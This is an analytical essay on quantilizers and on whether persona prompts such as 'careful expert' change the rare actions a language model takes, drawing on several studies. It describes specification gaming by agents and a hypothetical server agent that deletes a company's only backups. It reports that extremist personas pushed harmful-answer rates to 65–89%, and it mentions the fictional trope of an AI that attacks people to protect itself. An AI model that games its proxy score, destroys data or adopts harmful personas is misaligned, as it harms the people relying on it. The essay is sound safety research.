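# Persona prompts as imagined demonstrators: what telling a language model to be a careful expert changes

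## Quantilizers, base distributions and persona prompts

A persona prompt assigns a role to a language model, a program that continues text. Examples are "You are a careful expert in chemistry" and "You are an ethical advisor". People usually write these prompts to get a better answer or a different tone. One proposal in AI safety research would instead use a persona prompt to make the model generate sensible, human-like actions, from which a second procedure, called a quantilizer, would pick one. Whether the prompt can do this depends on what it changes in the model's behavior, and especially on whether it changes behavior that occurs only once in many thousands of tries.

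### What a quantilizer is

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, introduced quantilizers in a 2016 workshop paper, "Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization". A maximizer is an agent that takes whichever action scores highest, but a score rarely includes everything its designers care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of Taylor's work, describes a hypothetical system built to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists recorded cases, including a boat-racing program that kept circling to hit the same speed boost instead of finishing the race, and simulated creatures, evolved for walking speed, that grew long legs and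 fell over.

A quantilizer has a base distribution (a trusted assignment of probabilities to actions), a proxy score (an imperfect measure of success) and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the best-scoring part of the base distribution that adds up to a probability of q, and picks at random from that part, leaving the relative odds of the actions unchanged. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards 0 it becomes a maximizer limited to actions to which the base distribution gives some probability.

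Suppose an AI agent is asked to free space on a company's server, and its proxy score is the gigabytes freed. The base distribution might put most of its weight on clearing temporary files, some on compressing old logs, and one part in 100,000 on deleting the company's only backups. A maximizer deletes the backups because that frees the most space. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 draws from the best hundredth of the distribution, which includes the deletion but also a great many legitimate ways to clear a lot of space.

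In practice, a quantilizer works by sampling. It might draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them all, keep the best ten, and pick one of those at random. This resembles best-of-N sampling, a common technique that draws N replies from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) observes that best-of-N goes wrong when the score tracks real quality only on typical samples, which is the same failure that worried Taylor. Raising N makes best-of-N more extreme without limit, whereas a bigger batch only makes a quantilizer with a fixed q sample more accurately from the top fraction.

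### The cost bound

The attraction of the scheme is a guarantee. Write D(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) for any cost that the proxy score leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Then:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a,

and therefore Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The first line holds because the quantilizer keeps a slice of the base distribution with total probability q and rescales it to 1, which multiplies the probability of each action inside the slice by 1/q and sets the rest to zero. (An action on the edge of the slice may fit only in part, so its probability is multiplied by less; Carey proves that case.) Multiplying both sides by the cost and summing over all actions gives the second line. The expected cost of using the quantilizer is therefore at most 1/q times the expected cost of sampling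 actions directly from the base distribution, even if the cost function is unknown.

Suppose the harm rate, meaning the probability that one sampled output is harmful, is 1 in 100,000 under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can multiply that rate by at most 100, to 1 in 1,000. The server example reaches this limit because deleting the backups scores higher than every other action, so all of its probability falls within the top 1%. The rate would have stayed at 1 in 100,000 if harmful actions had scored no better than harmless ones on average, and quantilizing would have removed them if they had scored badly.

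The same limit holds for a finite batch. A batch of 1,000 draws contains 0.01 harmful ones on average, and each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being the final pick, so the chance of picking a harmful one is again at most 1 in 1,000.

MIRI reports that Taylor also proved quantilization optimal among strategies that keep costs low in this sense. If no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution, a quantilizer gets the highest expected score because it raises the best-scoring actions to that cap and drops all the others.

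### Why the tail has to be trustworthy

The guarantee only limits how much worse than the base distribution the quantilizer can be, so it gives no protection when the base distribution is bad. If the base distribution's harm rate is 1 in 100, for example, the same q = 0.01 gives a ceiling of 1 on the quantilizer's harm rate.

The part of the base distribution that matters is its tail, which here means the outputs that a model gives only rarely when someone samples the same prompt many times. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer discards 99% of the base distribution, which may well include the usual answer. Suppose two sources of behavior look identical in everyday use, but one has a harm rate of 1 in 10 million and the other 1 in 10,000. After quantilizing, the ceilings on their harm rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. A tester could not tell the sources apart with a few hundred questions. Even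 to be 95% confident that a harm rate is below 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 samples with no harmful ones. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum essay that applies Taylor's proposal to language models, says that one must be able to sample from the base distribution many times and never hit a bad output.

Human behavior is the natural candidate for such a source, and Taylor suggested a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. People often make mistakes, but someone working on a cure for cancer does not try to reduce cancer deaths by spreading another fatal disease. That plan would do well on a crude proxy score, but it is so improbable under a human base distribution that a quantilizer will hardly ever choose it. The essay *When to use quantilization* assumes that a teacher may forget to list some possible failures in the scoring rule but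 should not leave out mistakes the teacher often makes. The failures missing from the score should therefore be rare in the demonstrations. Carey turns this into a condition on the average hidden loss. If it is at most k in the demonstrations, it is at most k/q for the quantilizer, provided that the proxy score errs only by overrating actions.

Carey also tested quantilizers using recorded human play in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to stay upright and travel far, but the proxy score was its average forward lean. Agents trained only to maximize the proxy scored high on it and low on the real goal in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat them each time. The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of the human players. One with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other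 two. So the human data supplied much of the protection, and the gain from selecting within that data was uncertain.

Taylor's own analysis showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences.

### How a language model produces an action

Nobody can write out how likely a sensible person is to take each possible action, and few tasks outside games have thousands of recorded demonstrations. A language model trained on human writing looks like a way around this. It assigns probabilities to what people might write, including plans and commands, so one could describe a suitable person in the prompt (a good person, in the best-known version) and treat the samples as that person's likely actions. This person is an imagined demonstrator, known only from the description. What the samples represent depends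 on how the model generates them.

A language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men", and ever smaller amounts to thousands of others. The system draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, each as long as its token is probable. When an agent acts through text, such as by writing a computer command, its actions come from the same repeated draws.

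The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so any particular long reply is extremely improbable. If the most likely token had a probability of 0.45 at every step, a sample would consist of only the most likely tokens for its first seven steps about once in 270 draws. The tail is therefore best described by kinds of action, such as deleting the backups or leaving them alone, rather than by particular strings of words.

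Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token instead of sampling, so in principle it gives the same output each time for the same prompt. This is convenient for experiments, but it completely hides the tail of the output distribution, because an experimenter learns no more from a thousand greedy runs of one prompt than from the first.

At temperature T, the system raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, one near 0 gives nearly greedy decoding, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. The effect on rare tokens is large. If one token has a probability of 0.999 and the only other token has 0.001, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the smaller probability to about one in a million, while a temperature of 2 raises it to about 3%. But as Aboulalaâ stresses, temperature never removes the tail, because every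 token keeps some positive probability.

Removing unlikely tokens entirely requires truncation. The usual form, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9 to 0.95, and deletes the rest. This helps because if implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a reply of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model then builds on it. But truncation does not make a source safe, because it only removes unlikely tokens at each step, and a harmful plan can consist of likely ones. Because sampling settings change what a model produces, the base distribution depends on both the model and its settings, and a harm rate measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

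### What fine-tuning adds

Developers first train a language model to predict text. Using trillions of tokens, many of them from the web, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token becomes more probable. The result, a base model, continues a document the way similar documents tend to continue. If the prompt is a question, it may add more questions instead of answering.

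In fine-tuning, the training that comes afterwards, developers show the model examples of good replies to instructions and then typically use reinforcement learning to make highly rated replies more probable. This teaches the model to answer questions, keep a certain manner and refuse some requests. It also determines how the model behaves by default, when there is no persona prompt. The chat systems that most people use are fine-tuned, and so are most of the models in experiments on personas.

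This matters a good deal for a quantilizer because a base model's probabilities at least estimate what human writers would put next. After fine-tuning, they also reflect what raters rewarded, and there may never have been a human who behaved like the resulting assistant. *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), a study of role-play training, describes a common interpretation of fine-tuning as reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. But that penalty applies to an average over the model's outputs, so unlike a quantilizer's cap, it puts no fixed limit on how much more likely one rare output may become.

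### Where the persona prompt sits

A chat model receives its input as a series of labelled messages. The system message usually comes from an application's developer and sets general instructions, while user messages come from the person typing. A persona prompt can go in either place, and the choice can matter because AI developers train models to give some sources of instruction priority over others. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls its framework for deciding which instructions apply the "chain of command".

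Wherever the persona sits, it is only more text before the task. It doesn't change the model's weights, but it can change the probability of each next token, because the model computes those probabilities from all the preceding text. We can therefore compare two distributions over actions, one given the task alone and the other given the task and the persona.

Changing the system message can change a model's behavior. In *Beware of Your Po!*, putting a profile of the role in the system message raised a model's score on RoleBench, a test of role-playing, from 19.62 to 21.49. Adding unsafe guidelines there lowered its score on a safety test. The RoleBench gain is modest and concerns playing a part. The safety result shows a change in conduct, but guidelines that call for unsafe behavior are a much more direct instruction than a job title or a virtue.

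In the server example, putting "You are a careful systems administrator" before the task might make the model ask for confirmation before deleting anything in 99% of samples, up from 80%. If the chance of deleting the backups is still 1 in 100,000, the quantilizer's ceiling is still 1 in 1,000. If the persona cuts that chance to 1 in 10 million, the ceiling falls to 1 in 100,000. Or the model might take the same actions as often as before and describe them in the language of a cautious professional, so that the prompt only makes the replies more reassuring. Does a persona prompt change which actions are likely, which are possible but rare, or only how the model words them?

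There are three main views of what a persona prompt does. The first is that it selects a different demonstrator. The model has learned to imitate many kinds of people, and the persona determines whose behavior it reproduces, including their rare actions. The second is that the persona changes how the model sounds, but training determines what it does, so the careful administrator and the default assistant act in much the same way. The third is that a persona strengthens only what fine-tuning taught, so the word "careful" affects behavior mainly in situations where training rewarded care.

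## The view that a persona prompt selects a different demonstrator

Most documents have one author, whose knowledge, opinions and aims stay much the same throughout but vary widely between authors. A language model therefore predicts the next word better if it can infer from the opening what sort of person is writing. On this view, a persona prompt such as "You are a careful systems administrator" gives the model evidence about the author, and the model continues as such an author probably would, in actions as well as in tone.

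### Inferring the author

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, used a toy example to show how this kind of inference can arise. Equal numbers of three types of author write an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 of these articles without author labels, then sampled new articles from it. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The sampled articles contradicted one another, but about two thirds of them each kept to one coherent set of beliefs.

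Andreas also found that a simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. He could usually choose the type by setting that state. When he started the model in the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest.

The closest of Andreas's examples to a persona prompt comes from TruthfulQA, a test of questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. When Lin and colleagues introduced the answers as the work of a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. An introduction full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither introduction contained facts about the test questions, so the improvement must have come from knowledge the model already had. But both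 included sample answers to other questions, which may have caused much of the change, and about 42% of answers were still untruthful with the professor introduction. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes form partial and approximate representations of an author's beliefs and goals.

### A distribution of characters

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) think of the model as maintaining a distribution over all the characters who could have produced the text so far, rather than picking one and sticking to it. Each new piece of text narrows the distribution. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chat system to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, and finally asks what it was. If the user regenerates that last reply, the system will sometimes name a different object that also fits all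 the earlier answers, because it had not settled on one. They compare the system to a performer in improvised theater, as opposed to an actor who has studied a part.

On this view, if a quantilizer draws 1,000 actions with the same persona prompt, the actions may come from many different imagined people who all fit the description. Because the model's own words become part of the text, a careless step early in a reply also makes a careless author more probable for the rest of it. The range of possible characters is very wide. Shanahan and colleagues point out that the training text includes novels and screenplays, in which an artificial intelligence that attacks people to protect itself is a familiar character.

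Their account is about base models. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to fine-tuned systems such as Claude, the assistant made by their employer, Anthropic. They propose that a base model has learned a distribution over personas, and that each fine-tuning example serves as evidence that updates this distribution. If the example shows the assistant giving a certain reply, personas who would have given that reply become more probable. The result is still a distribution, and the text the model receives in use narrows it further. A persona prompt would be more evidence of this kind.

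Marks and colleagues cite an experiment that fits this view, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, and put the number of US states at 38. The training examples did not mention states, but a person who used those bird names would probably have lived when there were 38.

That experiment changed the model by training. Evidence about prompts comes from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy and "evil". Both training data and system prompts can strengthen or weaken these patterns, so fine-tuning and prompting seem to work partly through the same patterns, as the view requires. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns a model carries over from its first phase of training may be easier for researchers to interpret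 than new ones. If so, all such evidence overstates how much of the model's behavior comes from personas. They leave open whether an assistant has sources of goal-directed behavior outside the persona.

### The good-person prompt

Adam Jermyn connected this view to quantilizers in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (July 2022). His prompt begins "You are a good person who wants to accomplish", then states the task and introduces the person's own description of how to do it. A single sample would be about as safe and useful as the plan of a randomly chosen good person. For harder problems, Jermyn changed the description to "a good and extremely capable person", which he expected to increase both ability and danger.

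Jermyn also saw a problem with the word "good". The model might sample someone who wrongly thinks he is good, and this person would satisfy the prompt just as well. Jermyn thought it would be hard to get the intended person reliably, though perhaps possible if the prompt describes only a kind of person common in the training text.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explains the difficulty in more general terms. It treats a language model as a predictor of the text that a data-collection process would pick up. A prompt conditions the prediction on certain words having appeared. The paper calls this an "observation conditional" because the words are something one could observe, while the underlying facts can only be inferred from them. A prompt therefore can't condition directly on the author being good, only on a document that calls its author good, and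 vain people, swindlers and novelists also write such documents.

Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that no single solution exists. When they labeled the same title a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, it wrote an introduction announcing a full solution. The label changed the document the model predicted, but they could not tell whether the model was making its best attempt at a solution or just writing the kind of document that claims to have one. A prompt for a careful expert raises the same doubt, since the model may be imitating a careful expert or someone who writes like one.

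Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving the model more evidence, preferably evidence that is hard to fake. To rule out a joke or fiction, for example, a prompt could describe a document that stays online for several days, receives detailed independent reviews and carries signed endorsements from known researchers. Developers could also label the training text with web addresses and dates so that a prompt can specify a reliable source, although the model's predictions may still reflect the chance that a label is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues want the evidence to point to human authors in particular, because if the model predicts the output of an AI system instead, that system may be unsafe. A persona prompt in a chat window fits this advice badly, because the reply is labeled as coming from an AI assistant.

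### The view as a formula

All of these accounts describe the model's behavior as a mixture. In its simplest form:

P(action | prompt) = Σ P(type | prompt) × P(action | type),

where the sum runs over types of author. The probability of an action is the sum, over all types, of how probable the type is given the prompt times how probable the action is for that type. The first factor follows from Bayes' rule: P(type | prompt) is proportional to P(type) × P(prompt | type), which is how common the type is to begin with times how often such an author would fit the description.

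*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula to describe base models. In the paper's version, a type is an author's full state of mind, including emotions, beliefs and goals, and the preceding text can affect the action directly as well as through the type. The simpler version assumes the description matters only as evidence about the author.

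In an example with two types of author, 20% are careful and 80% are careless. Ninety percent of the careful authors would describe themselves as "a careful expert", but so would 30% of the careless ones, because they are less accurate about themselves.

| | Careful authors | Careless authors | All authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share before the prompt | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Fit the description | 90% | 30% | 42% |
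| Share after the prompt | 43% | 57% | 100% |
| Harm rate | 0.01% | 1% | 0.80% before, 0.58% after |

The prompt more than doubles the share of careful authors, which might make replies seem much better in ordinary use, but it cuts the harm rate by only about a quarter. Careless authors still make up more than half of all authors and cause over 99% of the harm. If harmful actions get the best proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws 1,000 samples will keep the best ten, and on average nearly six of those will be harmful. Without the persona prompt, the average would be about eight, and if every author were careful, it would be 0.1.

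To bring the harm rate down to 0.02%, the description would have to reduce the careless share to about 1%, so it would have to fit careful authors roughly 400 times as often as careless ones. In the example it fits them three times as often. Six independent pieces of evidence of that strength would be enough, because 3⁶ = 729. Synonyms aren't independent evidence, because someone who wrongly calls himself careful will probably also call himself thorough and responsible.

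Kang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about short descriptions, which they say leave a person massively underspecified. A model given the same few traits in two separate runs may add conflicting details. Kang and colleagues do not regard this as an error, because the two runs have continued as different people who share those traits. They recommend long life stories or samples of a particular person's own conversation. Such evidence would make an imagined demonstrator somewhat more like an observed one.

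Kang and colleagues also compared seven base models with their fine-tuned versions on five collections of conversations to see which represent human authors best. The base models gave real human replies about the same probability as their own samples, while the fine-tuned versions gave their own replies high probability and the human ones much less. The paper concludes that fine-tuning weakens a model's ability to take on a personality from the preceding text, which would limit this view mainly to base models. But the prompts asked the fine-tuned models to simulate an ordinary user, so the comparison didn't test how well they would respond to a description of a careful expert.

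Kang and colleagues' own solution resembles the scheme Jermyn had in mind. A base model generates a pool of candidate replies, and a fine-tuned model selects the best one without rewriting it. This combination had the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments. It is best-of-N sampling from a human-like source, and it would become a quantilizer if the fine-tuned model picked at random from the top fraction of replies. However, they were trying to simulate conversation realistically, which includes simulating careless people.

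The formula also limits how far a prompt can move a model from its starting point. Ryan Carey suggested in *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021) that a prompted model is like a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. P(action | prompt) can't exceed P(action)/P(prompt), because the action and the prompt together are no more probable than the action alone. In the two-type example, where the description fits 42% of authors, no action can become more than 2.4 times as likely. But the probability that a person would write one exact prompt of a dozen words is tiny, and dividing by it gives a limit far above 1. As Carey says, any such guarantee is very weak. Knowing that human writing is mostly harmless therefore gives almost no assurance about what follows a particular persona prompt.

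### Early evidence from impersonation

If the view is right, a persona should bring traits that the prompt does not mention. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* by adding phrases such as "If you were a 4-year-old" to the prompts for three kinds of task.

In each game of the first task, the model chose ten times between two slot machines with different average payouts and saw the reward after each choice. Vicuna-13B, a small fine-tuned model, played 2,000 games at each age for each of six wordings of the prompt. Rewards rose with the persona's age from 2 to 20 and then showed no significant change up to 60. Older personas also explored less and chose the machine that had paid better more often, a pattern psychologists have found in real children and adults. These were changes in the model's actions,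 because the researchers drew each choice from its probabilities for the two machines. The changes were small, with regression coefficients for age of −0.03 for exploring and 0.04 for exploiting what the model had already learned.

The second task used MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects. Vicuna answered as an expert in the subject being tested, a related subject, or an unrelated one. In all four broad fields, the matching expert scored highest, followed by the related experts and then the unrelated ones. The order was less clear in subjects where the model did little better than guessing, which makes sense if a persona can only draw on knowledge that the model has. Salewski and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer to each question, so their scores don't cover the less likely answers. Later studies have tested how far the gain from expert prompts holds up.

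For the third task, the personas described 200 kinds of bird and 196 kinds of car in about 45 words each. The researchers removed the names from the descriptions and had an image-recognition program match photographs to them. The program correctly identified about 4% of the car photographs using descriptions ChatGPT wrote as a 2-year-old, and 54.9% using those it wrote as a 20-year-old. ChatGPT's descriptions also worked about twice as well when the persona was the right expert, a car mechanic for cars or an ornithologist for birds, as when it was the wrong one.

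The car result shows that a persona can suppress knowledge the model has. It doesn't show whether the persona changes the model's behavior or only its wording, because a toddler's vocabulary alone would make descriptions of most cars sound alike. The slot-machine task is better evidence that the model makes decisions as the imagined person would, but its effects are much smaller. Neither task measured anything as rare or as serious as the harms that matter for a quantilizer.

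The personas also carried social stereotypes. ChatGPT described cars better when told to be a man than when told to be a woman, and it described both birds and cars better as a white person than as a black person. A prompt thus selects the person whom the training text associates with the description, including any prejudice. A "careful expert" would likewise have the habits and blind spots that writers tend to give careful experts.

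### What the view predicts

If this view is correct, an expert persona should make answers more accurate wherever experts in the training text were right more often than other authors and the model learned what they knew. It cannot supply knowledge the model lacks. The gain may still be small if fine-tuning has already made a well-informed author the default, so an ignorant persona is the better test, because it should make answers clearly worse.

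What the model refuses should depend on the person the prompt describes. A toxicologist persona might answer a question about lethal doses that the default assistant declines, while an ethical advisor might object to a business plan that the default assistant would carry out. A careful persona could therefore reduce over-refusal in one area and increase it in another, depending on what that person would consider normal work. Personas without scruples should produce more harmful replies, unless fine-tuning has made the model very unlikely to imitate such people.

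When the model acts as an agent, a persona prompt should change several related decisions together. A model told to be a careful systems administrator and asked to free space on a server should check that a recent backup exists and try a command on one file before running it on thousands. The prompt mentions neither precaution, but people who take one tend to take the other.

Rare harms should also become less frequent, but only as fast as the unwanted authors' share shrinks. The harm rate cannot fall below that share multiplied by the rate at which those authors do harm. The harmful samples should also look like the work of a different author. For example, a reply that ends by deleting the only backups should usually contain earlier signs of carelessness, such as a skipped check or a guessed file name, which a researcher with enough samples could look for. Changing "careful" to "extremely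 careful" should do little to prevent the rarest harms, because most of the careless authors who remain would also call themselves extremely careful.

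## The view that the persona sets the voice and the trained model sets the conduct

On the rival view, the persona prompt supplies only a name, a tone and some stated opinions. A prompt doesn't change the weights that fine-tuning set, so the model keeps its trained habits of action whatever role the prompt assigns. If this is right, a quantilizer meant to draw from an imagined expert draws from the model's default behavior instead, and it inherits the default harm rate.

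### The default assistant

If the default is already a kind of careful professional, a prompt that asks for one has little to change. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found that the default in three fine-tuned models fits this description rather well. They prompted each model to play 275 roles, averaged the internal activity behind its answers in each role, and looked for the dimension along which the roles differed most. In every model, this dimension ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional roles, such as analyst, reviewer and consultant. The default assistant lay almost at the professional end. When the researchers used character traits instead of roles, the assistant's end of the main dimension included "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm".

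Professional roles also left the model's identity mostly unchanged. When Qwen was given the role of a debugger and asked for its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model.

Personas far from the default had much larger effects. Lu and colleagues combined harmful questions with personas written to make a model comply, such as an extremist who promotes violence. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant. The view therefore can't be true of every persona, but it might still hold for the careful and ethical ones that people would choose for a quantilizer, because those are close to the default.

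The default assistant may itself be a persona. When Lu and colleagues shifted the internal activity of two base models toward the assistant's, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The assistant seems to come partly from human characters in the training text, as the persona selection model predicts. But the rival view still holds as long as this character is much harder to displace than the others.

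### Replaying choices without the persona

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that removes the persona and repeats the choice. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut off 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts between 50% and 70% of the way through. A language model turned the earlier part of each into a description of the story's world and a card for each main character, covering traits, values, relationships and secrets. One of six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then played all the main characters from that point on.

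A judge model picked out 3,846 decision points, where a character made a choice with consequences. At each one, the researchers ran the model again with the card replaced by the sentence "You are a character in this story." They kept the character's name, location and memories of events, as well as the transcript so far. In one story, the lady of a manor orders Caspar, a restorer, to separate from his companion. Caspar's card stresses loyalty, and GPT-5.5 has him refuse when the card is included. Without it, he walks towards the room as ordered and looks for exits.

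The judge placed every action on a five-step scale of forcefulness: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross. It also read each card and situation without seeing the action, and named the step that the persona called for, plus a neighboring step if the card clearly supported it. Two measures follow from these labels:

- Adherence is the share of choices in which the character's action fell within the range the persona supported.
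- Efficacy is the share in which it fell within that range and the action without the persona had a different label.

If a character would have done the same thing without the card, the character still adheres to it, but the card has had no visible effect. Caspar's refusal counts towards both measures.

Adherence was 80% to 86% across the six models, while efficacy was only 7% to 18%. In about three out of four choices, the default action was already within the persona's range, so an evaluator who looked only at adherence would have credited the personas with much that the models did anyway.

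The researchers also interviewed the characters during the stories to check that the personas had not faded. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100, and the figures above cover only the 2,824 decision points of characters who passed this check. A character's trait score had little correlation with how often the persona changed its choices (−0.22 to +0.09), though nearly all the characters scored well, and more varied scores would have made the correlations more informative. The card for Isolde, the lady of the manor, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. Playing her, Claude affirmed this in every interview with a perfect score, but it backed away from a forceful act that the card called for, just as it did without the card.

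Whole stories showed the same tendency. The human authors had settled or nearly settled the central conflict by the end of 39 of the 40 stories, while each model had done so in only 3 to 10. The models' characters kept their goals and waited. GPT-5.5 also replayed every story without personas, and those versions left the conflict even less settled.

### Two factors in each action

Zhang and colleagues describe a choice as the product of two factors:

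P(action | persona, situation) ∝ q(action) × w(action).

Here q is how strongly the persona calls for the action in that situation, and w is how readily the model produces it under any persona. The sign ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. The model does what the card implies if w is the same for every action. If q is the same for every action, only the model's default, w, affects the choice. If w is zero for some action, no persona can produce it.

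On this view, the model's own tendency to avoid reckless conduct still affects its output, however vividly the prompt describes a reckless author. In the first view's mixture formula, by contrast, enough evidence for such an author shifts all the probability to that author's habits.

The formula explains less than it seems to, because if two distributions both give every action some probability, we can always write the first as the second multiplied by a suitable factor. The formula is therefore a substantive claim only if w stays the same across personas and q stays the same across models, and Zhang and colleagues use it mainly to organize their measurements. A weight of exactly zero is also an idealization, since without truncation every action keeps some probability, which a quantilizer can then multiply.

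Even when a model has a strong default, a persona can change how often it takes rare actions. Suppose that by default a model asks before deleting anything 80% of the time, clears temporary files without asking almost 20% of the time, and deletes the backups once in 100,000 tries. A careful persona multiplies the weight on asking first by five and leaves the other weights unchanged. With the probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, the model asks first 95% of the time and deletes the backups once in 420,000 tries. If the persona also divides the weight on destroying data by 100, the model still asks first 95% of the time but deletes the backups only once in 42 million tries. A few thousand ordinary choices could not distinguish these two personas, although the ceilings on a quantilizer's harm rate would differ by a factor of 100.

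### When the persona calls for crossing a line

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model "sets a ceiling" on how far a character will go. Their results by type of call, pooled over the six models, only partly support this.

| What the persona calls for | Share of choices | Followed with the persona | Same step without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield: give way or drop a claim | 4.5% | 67% | 59% |
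| Hold: wait or avoid acting | 6.8% | 69% | 66% |
| Press: pursue a goal by ordinary means | 52.9% | 86% | 80% |
| Oppose: openly refuse, accuse or demand | 18.3% | 85% | 70% |
| Cross: use force, threats, theft or deception, or break a rule | 17.5% | 80% | 66% |

When a persona called for crossing a line, the character did so four times out of five. Five of the models followed such calls 79% to 87% of the time, and GPT-5.5 64% of the time. Crossing a line is the top of the scale, so every miss on these calls counts as falling short. This weakens the paper's case for a ceiling, which is that characters fell short on 20% of these calls and at most 8% of the others. Characters more often missed calls to yield or hold, about a third of the time, and nearly always by being more forceful than the card implied. A model that training had made cautious should have found those calls the easiest to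 follow.

The persona also substantially raised the rate at which the models crossed a line when it called for that, from 66% by default to 80%, which removes about two fifths of the shortfall. It had a similar effect on calls to oppose. When the default fell outside the persona's range, five of the six models followed the persona more often than not. The defaults leaned modestly towards caution. They were weaker than the card called for in about one choice in six and stronger in about one in ten.

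However, the label "crossing a line" covers everything from hiding an important fact to violence, so the figures can't show whether the models followed the milder calls and held back on the worst ones.

### What the story experiment can't measure

The finding that personas change fewer than one choice in five is closer to a minimum than an estimate. The researchers removed the card but kept the transcript, which the card had already shaped. If Caspar has defended his companion for twelve rounds, a model can infer his loyalty without the card. An appendix to the paper shows that, under two assumptions, the true share of changed choices lies between efficacy and adherence, which for GPT-5.5 are 17% and 86%.

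Even the lower figure is uncertain. The researchers drew one action with the card and one without it, at a temperature of 0.7. Two draws from the same prompt would also sometimes get different labels, and the researchers did not repeat draws to measure how often. The judge may also have overcounted differences. On a sample that deliberately included many disagreements between persona and default, the judge's labels gave an efficacy of 25%, while labels from the three human annotators, who co-wrote the paper, gave 18%. The annotators agreed only moderately with one another about which step an action belonged to (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

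Some of the caution could have come from the instructions, which told every character in every condition that hesitation, refusal and waiting were acceptable and that it should never add drama for its own sake. The fictional setting also matters. Theft in a story hurts nobody, so a model might be bolder in fiction than with a real server, or it might follow the conventions of the genre.

For a quantilizer, the sample is also far too small. If a kind of harmful act had never occurred in the 2,824 choices, one could be 95% confident only that its average rate was below about 1 in 940. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer could then commit it more than a tenth of the time. Each choice also arose in a different situation and was sampled only once, so the experiment doesn't measure the tail in any one situation.

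### Trained preferences under opposing prompts

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training with prompting more cleanly by training a known preference into four small models and then prompting for the opposite. They trained one version of each model towards "Thinking" (logic and consistency) and another towards "Feeling" (empathy and personal values), two types from a popular personality test. Then they told each version to make decisions in the opposite way.

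In one model, Llama 3.2 3B, a Thinking prompt removed nearly all the effect of training towards Feeling on how the model described itself, but only part of the effect on what it chose. The Feeling version gave Feeling answers to 83% of the items on a personality questionnaire. The Thinking prompt cut this to 11%, almost the same as for the original model with that prompt. In a second test, the model chose between two slot machines after seeing fewer results from one than from the other. The original model picked the less-tried machine 74% of the time and the Feeling version 31%. The Thinking prompt raised the Feeling version to 66%, but the original model reached 79% with the same prompt.

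Across 138 such comparisons, the trained shift kept its direction in 73.9% and reversed in 26.1%. The first figure is generous because Liu and colleagues counted a shift of zero as retained. Judging by the published percentages, about a quarter of the retained cases were zero shifts, and excluding them lowers the share to roughly two thirds. Shifts that became much smaller also counted as retained.

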